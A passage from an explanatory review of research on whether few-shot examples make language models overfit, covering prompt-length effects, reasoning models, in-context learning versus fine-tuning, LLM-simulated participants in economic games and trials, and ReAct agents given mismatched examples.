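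More wrong labels made benign overfitting harder. With 30% of labels wrong, the classifier matched 68% of new labels in 500 dimensions, close to the maximum of 70%, but only 63% in 1,500 dimensions, although $\mu$ was longer. Chandrupatla and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but the classifier was still quite accurate, because matching 63% of these labels corresponds to matching about 83% of the true classes.

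They also gave GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model similar problems in text form. These models often classified new cases well but did worse on the examples themselves. The researchers hid each example's label before asking about it, so the models had no label to memorise. A test for benign overfitting in a language model would need to leave the wrong labels in the prompt.

### Where the comparison breaks down

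A fitted curve stays the same after its data is deleted, so the quadratic would still predict 0.4 without the three measurements. Examples in a prompt affect the output only while they are there, and removing them restores the old output distribution. Bad examples are therefore much easier to correct than bad training, provided that someone notices them.

The quadratic's coefficients are also fixed before it is evaluated at $x = 4$. A language model processes the new case together with the examples, so it can give more weight to the relevant ones. In the invented prompt about student products, the line about commuting could lead the model to disregard the three dormitory ideas. The quadratic cannot disregard a point that no longer applies. Premise 4 concerns whether models do this well.

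The largest difference is probably the model's training, which acts as a strong prior in the Bayesian account. The quadratic was fitted to only three points, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so a few unusual examples need not affect it as much. In this respect, training resembles the penalty that brought the quadratic's prediction back up to 3.4.

A strong prior can also cause errors. The models that Kossen and colleagues tested never fully adopted reversed labels, however many examples the prompt contained. Both this failure and the tendency to propose digital products, which Carichon and colleagues found, are closer to bias than to variance.

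Finally, measuring test error requires a way to mark answers right or wrong, which is easy for classification but harder for product ideas. Purchase intent among the new customers could serve as a score, but it would not detect a loss of diversity.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

More examples from the same source should generally make a fitted curve more accurate on new cases, but in several studies of prompts, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls as examples are added. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program does, and non-functional ones, such as speed or security. The prompts contained between 0 and 160 examples. Software chose examples that shared words with the new case, while keeping the categories balanced.

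On PURE, the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples, then gradually declined as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On a harder task with 12 categories, the Llama and Gemma models declined sharply, but the two GPT models did not drop significantly, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

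This doesn't look much like classical overfitting. Tang and colleagues suggest that the turning point depends on how well a model handles long prompts and how relevant the examples are. Their selection method could also contribute to the decline, because it adds the most similar examples first, so a prompt with 160 examples contains many that are less relevant than those in a prompt with 10. They also didn't test the models on the examples themselves, so there is no training error to compare with the test error.

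*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) found a much flatter curve with GPT-4o-mini. Across six sets of questions on mathematics, logic, common sense and facts, average accuracy was 74.5% with no examples, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. When software picked five relevant examples from the same 300 for each question, the average was 78.3%. None of the tested differences between the best configurations was statistically significant. The other 295 examples seem to have neither helped nor harmed accuracy much.

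Other studies found that the shape of the curve depends on the model and the task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tested whether models can detect deception, GPT-4o improved at first and then declined, while Llama 3.1 kept improving on two datasets. Gemma 2 improved on one dataset but eventually declined on two others.

Performance can also start to decline with the first example. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories. The table gives their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lower when a model assigns articles to a category wrongly or misses articles that belong in it.

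| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

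Dwivedi and Soni suggest that one or two examples led Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the examples instead of giving a label. A simpler explanation is that one, two or three examples can't cover four categories. Liu found that one-sided examples can strongly bias a model's answers, and Llama 3.3 70B did better once there were enough examples for every category. This doesn't explain why that model still scored lower than it did with no examples, or why Llama 4 Scout did so badly with eight. The study also used only one fixed selection for each number of examples, so some of the variation may be due to the particular examples chosen.

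The way researchers score answers can exaggerate a decline. With five examples, Llama 3.3 70B initially scored 0.256 because the software that extracted its answers failed on 76% of them. A corrected version raised the score to 0.785. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the failures to long answers with the label at the end, but the original code printed in their paper would have found the label in their sample answer. The cause of the failures is therefore unclear, and this model's curve needs replicating.

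### Reasoning models

In reasoning models, examples could affect the reasoning as well as the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open reasoning model, states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. It recommends describing the problem and the output format without examples.

Later tests of the same model show that this is too general. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, asked models to place about 550 Amazon reviews on a five-point scale from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate with any number of examples they tried than with none:

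| Model | 0 examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 81.7% |

Both models' performance peaks and then declines, although GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. Only one set of examples was tested at each size, so the peak at 30 may be partly due to the particular reviews in that set.

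The task may explain why examples helped here. Examples can show a model where these researchers drew the line between "positive" and "strongly positive", which it cannot work out by reasoning. In a mathematics problem, the model can often work out the answer from the problem, so examples are less useful. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning by making real-world situations absurd, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 answered everything correctly without examples. With examples, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the situation.

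Examples can also make a model reason too little. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, models did notably worse on mathematics and science with three examples than with none, but most did better on question answering and summarisation. The examples gave only final answers, and the researchers suspect that this made the models less likely to work through the problems. They did not test this by adding worked solutions.

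*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some support for that explanation. When base models were tested on mathematics problems, they generally did better with examples that showed longer reasoning. The researchers left examples out on harder problems because the examples could limit how long the models reasoned. An example that is adequate for an easy problem may therefore teach a model to stop too early on a hard one. This is a clear case of examples constraining a model, but more data of the same kind would not fix it.

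Tests on newer models show that examples can still help a great deal when the models cannot reason at length. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used a puzzle in which fruit names stand for points on a graph, and the model has to name the point two steps to the right. The researchers limited answers to 16 tokens and turned reasoning off or down. GPT-6.1-Terra's accuracy rose above 80% with 32 examples, and examples generally helped stronger models substantially.

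There is less evidence on what happens when a model can both reason freely and use many examples. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested two versions of Gemini 2.0, one with a reasoning module and one without, on algebra. Both generally benefited from examples, even on problems harder than those in the examples. Performance levelled off at around 10 examples and, in most cases, declined beyond 50. The newest models may behave differently.

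### Learning from context compared with fine-tuning

If examples in a prompt cause overfitting, they may cause more or less of it than fine-tuning on the same material. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents, or a large part of them, in the prompt.

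One test used facts about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The training text gave the name first, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, because it chose other names that had appeared as answers in training, regardless of the description. The fine-tuned model had learned its training data in too narrow a form.

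Putting the documents in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. The advantage was still large for syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements, but smaller for reversals of statements about nonsense words. In a larger set of invented facts, having the documents in the prompt hardly helped the model draw conclusions about a category from learning only which broader category it belonged to. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, sometimes did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

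Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to make fine-tuning less narrow. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write out further conclusions from them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data often did better than one given the original documents in its prompt. So part of the problem was the form of the data rather than fine-tuning itself.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found no such advantage for prompts. They gave 18 open models strings of symbols from an invented grammar, then tested whether the models assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with one mistake. Most models did better with fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt when the test strings came from the same grammar. When the researchers changed between one and five of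 the grammar's rules, the two methods performed about the same, and both did well only on the altered grammar closest to the original.

These results suggest that a large gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases is not always a reason to avoid a method. Fine-tuning had the larger gap in this experiment only because it did better on the familiar grammar, and it was no worse on the unfamiliar ones.

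The two studies probably disagree because they tested different abilities. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models could draw conclusions from stated facts, which a model can look up in its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models could pick up a pattern from many strings, using models with at most 13 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Learning from past product ideas takes some of both abilities, since a model can look up what sold but has to infer why.

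### Three claims behind the word "overfitting"

"The prompt overfits" could mean that the model memorises the examples, relies on their accidental features, or gives answers that fail when the data-generating process changes. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true without the others.

A model has memorised an example if it reproduces the example's answer when the same case comes up again, even if the answer is wrong. One can test for this by putting some wrong answers in the prompt and asking about those cases while the examples are still there. A model that repeats the wrong answers might still do very well on every other case, as in benign overfitting, so a positive result would not be enough to show that the prompt is bad. Copying an answer into a different case, as in the vowel-counting task of Ali and colleagues, is a more harmful error.

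Accidental features are ones that the examples happen to share but that are irrelevant to an answer's quality. If all three product ideas had names beginning with B, a model that proposed only such names would be relying on an accidental feature. This is the closest equivalent to the quadratic that follows errors in measurement, because another set of examples from the same source would probably have different accidental features. Swapping in such a set should therefore change the output. More examples, or more varied ones, should reduce the problem.

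A model that has learned exactly the right pattern can still fail when the data-generating process changes. Suppose that $y$ equals $x$ up to 2 and then stays at 2. The least-squares line fits the three measurements very well, but at $x = 4$ it predicts 3.7 when the true value is 2. Thousands of extra measurements between 0 and 2 would make the line more precise without correcting this error. A prompt fitted to one experiment can fail for the same reason when a researcher uses it to predict another.

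The case against past examples depends mainly on this last claim. Students in small dormitory rooms may want products that save space, so the three ideas may share that theme for a good reason. The theme becomes a problem when the customers live at home and the model still follows it. Calling this overfitting is misleading if it suggests that more winning ideas from dormitory residents would solve the problem, since they would make the old pattern look even more reliable.

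## Overfitting to one experiment in simulated participants

Simulated participants are a good place to look for overfitting, because a researcher can fit a prompt to one experiment, run a different experiment with real people, and compare their choices with the model's.

The dictator game described earlier shows why the second experiment has to differ from the first. The rule "offer between $6 and $9" passes any test on other offers from the $20 game but cannot be followed when the sum is only $5. Manning and Horton describe such a rule as overfitted to the whole data-generating process, not just to one sample of offers.

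### The 11–20 money request game

Manning and Horton tested the idea on a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a 20-shekel bonus. The safe request is 20, but someone who expects the other player to request 20 should request 19, and someone who expects 19 should request 18. Economists call the reasoning behind these choices level-0, level-1 and level-2.

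Arad and Rubinstein also ran two variants. In the costless version, a request of 20 still pays 20, but every lower request pays 17 plus any bonus, so going below 19 costs nothing extra. In the cycle version, a player can also win the bonus by requesting 20 when the other player requests 11. The table gives the percentage of students who made each request.

| Version | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
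|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (108 students) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Costless (53 students) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| Cycle (72 students) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |

When GPT-4o played the basic game 1,000 times without special instructions, it requested 19 in 87% of them. Manning and Horton then wrote ten instructions, most of which described levels of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". They ran each one 100 times and looked for the mixture that best matched the students. Let $P$ be the distribution of the students' requests and $\hat P_\theta$ the distribution that the model produces with instruction $\theta$. The selection method finds the weights $w_\theta$ that solve

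$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P, \sum_{\theta} w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1,\; w_\theta \ge 0$$

where $d$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The instruction for levels 1 to 3 received 47% of the weight, and one for levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Most of the rest went to an agent that picks low numbers at random and one that takes the safest option.

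Manning and Horton report the fit as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a human distribution $P$ and a prediction $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the prediction gives less probability to things that people often do. Suppose 20% of people request 20, 50% request 19 and 30% request 18. A prediction of 30%, 40% and 30% for those requests has a divergence of 0.03, while a prediction of 5%, 90% and 5% has a divergence of 0.52. The divergence has no upper limit, and a few choices to which the prediction gives almost no probability can account for most of it.

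### Agents that always pick the same number

For comparison, Manning and Horton built agents that had nothing to do with strategic reasoning. One set had ten agents, each instructed to always pick a particular number from 11 to 20. Since 32% of the students requested 17, the best mixture of these agents gives a 32% share to the one that always picks 17, and so on for the other numbers. The other sets were 20 historical figures and the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types.

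All the weights came from the basic game. The table shows the KL divergence from the students' choices, so lower is better.

| Agents | Basic game | Costless version | Cycle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Levels of strategic reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Always pick a given number | 0 | Worse than no instructions | Worse than no instructions |
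| Historical figures | 2.16 | Worse than no instructions | Worse than no instructions |
| Myers–Briggs types | 2.36 | Worse than no instructions | Worse than no instructions |

The agents that always pick the same number fit the basic game perfectly, but they can't respond to new rules. The share of students who requested 19 rose from 12% in the basic game to 40% in the costless version and 47% in the cycle version, while the agents would still request it 12% of the time.

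They are, in effect, a copy of the original human data. Manning and Horton calculate a divergence of 1.26 between the students' choices in the basic and costless games, and 1.00 between the basic and cycle games. So the human choices from the basic game, used without adjustment, predicted choices in the two variants less accurately than the untuned model did.

The historical figures failed by underfitting instead, like the method in the previous section that always predicts the average. Even the best mixture of them, with 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, barely improved on the untuned model in the basic game.

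The variants are a fairly easy test for the strategic agents. Arad and Rubinstein had already used all three games to argue that people mostly reason at levels 0 to 3 or choose at random, so instructions based on their theory were likely to suit all three.

### Games that nobody had played before

As a harder test, Manning and Horton wrote four new games, three with numbers from 1 to 10 and one with numbers from 1 to 7, and analysed the choices of 955 people recruited online. The divergence of the strategic agents was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without special instructions across the four games.

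The new players behaved differently from the students. In the basic 1–10 game, their most common choice was 8, whereas the students' most common choice corresponds to 7. In two of the four games, the strategic agents predicted the new players' choices better than the students' data did. An earlier experiment can therefore mislead when the population changes, even if the new game has the same strategic structure.

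Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying features such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In one of these games, two players each choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive two points less than that number. Both get another 10 points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, they had 4,249 people in 1,490 games. Random sampling lets them estimate how well the agents do on average across the whole family, instead of only in games they chose themselves.

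With about three players per game, nobody can estimate the human distribution in any single game, so its KL divergence from a prediction is unknown. But one can still estimate which of two predictions, $Q_A$ or $Q_B$, is closer on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{Q_A(y)}{Q_B(y)}\right] = D(P \,\|\, Q_B) - D(P \,\|\, Q_A)$$

The left side requires only the probabilities that each method gave to the choices people made. Manning and Horton mixed 20% random play into most of the predictions so that no choice had a probability of zero, then averaged the left side over the games.

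| Strategic agents compared with | Probability given to people's choices, as a multiple | Games in which the strategic agents predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 | 71.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 64.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62.2% |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.22 | Not given here |

The cognitive hierarchy model is an established economic model of players who reason to different depths. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The strategic agents beat both, although Manning and Horton had built them months earlier using data from just 108 students.

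The last row makes this less impressive. The strategic agents gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as the untuned model did, but only 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess, so the uniform guess must have beaten the untuned model by a factor of about 1.26. GPT-4o without instructions was therefore a weak baseline. The strategic agents were significantly better than the uniform guess under only 7 of the 11 bonus rules. They do transfer to new games, but they leave a lot of human behaviour unexplained.

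### From fitted instructions to examples

Manning and Horton fitted instructions to human data rather than supplying few-shot examples, so their experiments don't measure the effect of examples. Their point about testing still applies, because examples could also lead a model to follow a rule that works in only one experiment.

A model given few-shot examples won't necessarily fail as badly as an agent instructed to always pick 17. That agent can't adapt, but a model with 108 students' requests in its prompt can still read the new rules and consider how those students would respond to them. Premise 4 addresses whether it does so.

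The Bayesian account explains why more examples from one experiment may not help. Suppose that, in the $20 game, the rules "offer $6 to $9" and "offer somewhat less than half" both make offers of $6, $7, $8 and $9 equally likely. The model's relative belief in the two rules then stays at its prior, however many offers from that game it sees. But a single offer of $2 from the $5 game would rule out the first rule. Two examples from different experiments could therefore be more useful than many from one. Manning and Horton make a similar point about fitting instructions to several games at once.

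### Human answers in the prompt

Studies that did put human data in the prompt have mostly tested the model on the experiment the data came from. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, simulated users of apps that help people quit smoking or improve their mental well-being. From a user's state (such as how important quitting felt) and an action by the app (such as offering feedback from a human coach), the model predicted how much effort the user would make and the user's next state. The researchers used these predictions to train a program that chooses the app's actions.

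They tested five models without examples. For three studies on quitting smoking, they also gave Llama-3.3-70B between two and ten real records in which the app had taken the same action. The effect depended on the study and on what the model had to predict:

- Predictions of the user's next state improved clearly in two studies and slightly in the third, where only five or ten examples helped.
- Predictions of effort improved in one study, stayed about the same in another, and got worse with more examples in the study on human feedback.
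- The resulting programs mostly didn't improve. In the feedback study, the program was already close to the best possible without examples. With five or ten examples it did equally well, and with other numbers it did worse.

The real records came from the same studies that supplied the correct answers, so this does not test transfer to other studies. It should have been the easiest case for examples, but the results were mixed. Real records alone, between 40 and 200 per action, were also enough to beat every model. A researcher with that much data has little need for a model of the same experiment and would be more interested in predicting a different one.

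*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* found that human data made simulated behaviour more varied. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude models act as sellers who set a minimum price in 60 rounds of an auction. Across all rounds, the standard deviation of minimum prices was 23.3 for people, 11.7 for GPT-4o and about 8 for the Claude models. Giving the models part of a real person's history and asking them to continue it brought them closer to human behaviour, but they remained less varied than people. Premise 2 therefore seems to fail here, probably because the models' behaviour was so uniform to begin with.

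*Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) tested how well models could predict what people would choose to pay for music performances and art. Models had difficulty matching individual choices, and their answers clustered at particular prices, but real responses to the same questions made them significantly more accurate.

Examples can also have very little effect. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models were given 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney and then predicted that person's other decisions. In the strict version of the task, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose only from 56.3% to 57.5%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 76.6%, and a small neural network reached 82.4%. The decisions therefore contained a usable pattern that the language model mostly failed to pick up, which is closer to underfitting than to overfitting.

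Some researchers deliberately leave human answers out of the prompt. Feng and colleagues included a condition without them to find out how each model behaves by default. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) adapted the instructions from nine experiments on business decisions and gave models the same tasks as the human participants. Such a zero-shot prompt doesn't steer the model towards known answers, so any resemblance to people must have another source. The models usually reproduced the main effects, such as sellers setting higher minimum prices when there are more bidders. But the distribution of their answers often differed from people's, partly because the answers varied too much or too little.

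### Transfer to new rules and new games

Na and colleagues ran the closest test of whether human data in a prompt helps with a new experiment. The profiles in their prompts give a score for each trait and the behaviour that supports it. For example, an entry might score a player 8 out of 10 for withdrawing after bad treatment, and list contributions of 20, 20 and 18, then 4 after two other players gave nothing. The prompt therefore includes part of the person's record, although in a more processed form than an ordinary example.

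Na and colleagues used three families of games: public-goods games, bargaining games, and Manning and Horton's money request games. In public-goods games, players decide how much to put into a shared account. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. For each family, they chose the most useful traits using one set of games, then tested the profiles on different people in games with different rules. For example, they chose traits using bargaining games with two or three types of chip and tested on games with four.

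In the table, a score of 100 means the simulated results were about as close to the human results as another human sample would be, and a score of 0 means they were no better than an uninformed guess.

| Game family | No profile | Profile with one trait | Profile with every trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

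Data from earlier experiments therefore helped considerably when the rules changed, which counts against a strong version of the argument. Adding more data had no clear benefit, and in the bargaining games the full profile scored well below the single trait. Some individual traits made predictions less accurate than having no profile did. In the public-goods games, these included how readily a player rewarded others. A researcher who pastes in everything known about a person could therefore lose accuracy.

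The test is easier than it looks for two reasons. In the money request games, the profiles came from games with the same bonus rule as the new game. The scores also pool requests across all games with that rule, so a simulation could get the overall mix of requests right while predicting the wrong requests for particular games.

Results were much less reliable when the researchers used profiles from one family of games in another, for instance from public goods to bargaining. Some of these profiles improved predictions, while others made them worse than using no profile. A transfer that worked in one direction could fail in the other. Past human data thus seems to help predict behaviour in new versions of a game, but not dependably in a different kind of game. Na and colleagues didn't test unprocessed records, so it is unclear whether ordinary examples would transfer as well.

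### Transfer to a new trial

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested transfer by fine-tuning in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*. They trained four open models on 87,680 records from eight vaccination experiments and six surveys, then simulated two other field trials that tried to increase COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. In the held-out part of the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Predicting no effect for every Swedish treatment was more accurate overall than any of these models.

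Training on a pilot, a random fifth of the trial, produced much more plausible numbers, but the models mainly reproduced the pilot's result. The estimated payment effect in the pilot was 1.6 points, and the models trained only on the pilot predicted between 1.6 and 2.8. This is overfitting in the ordinary sense, because the pilot and the test data came from the same trial and differed by chance. A larger pilot should reduce the problem, but more records from the other vaccination experiments might not correct a mismatch with the new trial.

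In Ghana, the models also relied on an accidental feature of the prompts, which named each participant's village. They linked the effects to those names instead of to the treatments. A small cash payment appeared to raise vaccination by 22.4 points in the pilot villages. Elsewhere, the models predicted a rise of only 1.8 to 6.6 points, when the real figure was 13.3. But the human estimates are noisy, so the data can't show whether the models trained on the pilot learned anything real about the treatments.

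Training on a wider range of experiments can work better. Kolluri and colleagues collected 210 experiments, used 170 for training and held out the other 40. A model trained on 10% of the participants in the 170 experiments predicted individual answers in the held-out 40 more accurately than GPT-4o. This measures something different from the vaccination study, since a model can predict individual answers well and still be wrong about how a treatment changes them. But it suggests that variety across experiments matters more than the number of people in each one.

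### Descriptions of the participant

Many researchers only describe the person the model should simulate, without using past answers or fine-tuning. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing such descriptions. They reconstructed 12 well-known experiments in psychology and economics and ran them on ten models with four agent designs. The first design had no description. The others added an instruction to act as a human participant, then demographic details such as age and occupation, and finally a life story.

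Their main score measures whether people and agents support the same conclusion. Let $\pi_h$ be the probability that an effect exists given the human data, and $\pi_a$ the same probability given the agents' data. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\pi_h \pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

If an effect is 95% probable given the human data and 20% probable given the agents' data, the score is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23. The highest average score across all models and designs was 0.53. Altering the description produced the largest changes, and larger models were not consistently better.

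A later paper from the same group, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), shows that the gains and losses from these changes often cancel out. It revised the scoring and examined 45 hypotheses from the 12 experiments. The instruction to act as a participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 15. Demographic details raised the average score by 0.034. Life stories made almost no difference on average, but improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11.

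It is therefore easy to overfit an agent design to one kind of experiment. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash in the later paper are a clear example:

| Description | Individual cognition | Strategic games | Social psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Act as a participant | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Demographic details added | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Life story added | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

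A researcher who tuned this model on the cognition experiments would add life stories and get the best cognition score of any model and design in the study. In the strategic games, those agents would do far worse than agents without a description. Each column covers only four experiments, so chance may explain some of the difference, and the descriptions contain no past answers. Even so, the table shows why a prompt that works in one experiment may be a poor choice for another.

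### When the model already knows the study

A successful prediction is weak evidence of transfer if the model learned the result in training. For example, GPT-4o predicted a payment effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish vaccination trial. This matches the published estimate rather than the 4.7 points in the data that Batistoni and colleagues held back for testing. The model's training data are secret, so the researchers couldn't check whether they included the published paper.

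A model can have a study in its training data and still simulate it badly. Batistoni and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose public training data includes the Swedish trial, and it did not reproduce the trial's results. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu and colleagues found that models usually recognised the classic experiments but still simulated them badly. Rewording the tasks and removing identifying details changed scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the overall results, though it could still explain a success on a particular experiment.

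Few-shot examples could make the problem worse, because real answers from a famous experiment may help a model recognise it and recall the published findings. Randomly generated games avoid most of this risk. Manning and Horton's family of games includes the original 11–20 game, but almost all the others were new. Na and colleagues used human data that became public after the stated training cutoffs of their main models.

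Even without leakage, a model's agreement with human results in one experiment doesn't justify trusting it in another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* criticises researchers who check a model against some human results and then use it in a related setting without further adjustment. It cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none, so a researcher who checked only the known effects would have been far too confident in the models.

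The paper recommends statistical calibration for studies that need reliable conclusions. In the simplest version, the researcher collects answers from some real people in the new experiment and uses the model's average error in predicting those answers to correct its other predictions. Suppose the model predicts an average offer of $4.00 across a large simulated sample. If it overestimates the offers of 100 real people by $0.70 on average, the corrected estimate is $3.30.

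Calibration can keep a model's bias out of the result, but the gain may be small. In Sweden, combining human data with the best model's predictions helped as much as adding up to 15% more participants, and a simple regression on four survey questions did almost as well. Calibration requires human data from the new setting, so it can't correct a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run.

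## Imitation and adaptation in agents that act over many steps

Premise 4 is that a model keeps following its examples when the case has changed. An agent that acts over many steps has two chances to stop following them. It can recognise from the task description that an old example doesn't fit, or it can try the old procedure, get an unexpected result and change its approach. A model that answers a single request, such as one for product ideas, has only the first chance.

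### Household tasks with the wrong examples

Some of the earliest evidence concerns ReAct, a prompting method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes some brief reasoning and then an action, and software adds the result to the prompt before the next step. One of the original tests used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The agent issues commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads what is there. The game has six types of task: putting one object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. The standard prompt contains two worked examples of the same type as the new task.

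Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, replaced one or both of these examples with examples of another task type. An agent that had to heat something might get examples of simply putting an object somewhere. The task types share up to 80% of the actions in their solutions. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

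| Model | Both examples of the right type | One right, one wrong | Both wrong | One example of every type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | Prompt too long |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60.0% | 6.6% | 50.0% |

With two examples of the wrong type, every model failed almost completely. Verma and colleagues also report a significant drop with one wrong example, but only GPT-3.5 Instruct clearly got worse. GPT-4 completed 10 of 60 tasks instead of 14, and Claude 3 Opus completed two more than before. When the prompt contained one example of each of the six types, so that five were wrong for the task, the three models that could fit them all in did about as well as usual. These models could therefore ignore unsuitable examples when the prompt also included a suitable one, though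 the researchers made this easier by putting the right example last, the position that worked best.

When the examples involved putting one object somewhere and the task involved two, the success rate of GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9%, even though the agent only had to repeat the procedure.

These results are weaker evidence for premise 4 than they look, because the comparison has no condition without examples. The agents may have failed because nothing in the prompt showed them the right procedure, rather than because the wrong examples misled them. Similarly, a model asked for student products might fail because it has no idea what commuters want, rather than because the examples led it to propose dormitory storage for them.

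Another test is more suggestive of copying. Verma and colleagues replaced the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the new task kept the original names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, and GPT-4's fell from 23.3% to 13.3%. An agent that copied "cupboard" into its commands would fail because the game has no object by that name. But GPT-3.5 Instruct did slightly better with the synonyms, so even among models of that period, not all had this weakness.

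The study also supports the earlier point about examples that contain only successes. When the researchers added two failed actions to each example, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 50.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%. The other two models' success rates changed little.

### Skills that look relevant but do not apply

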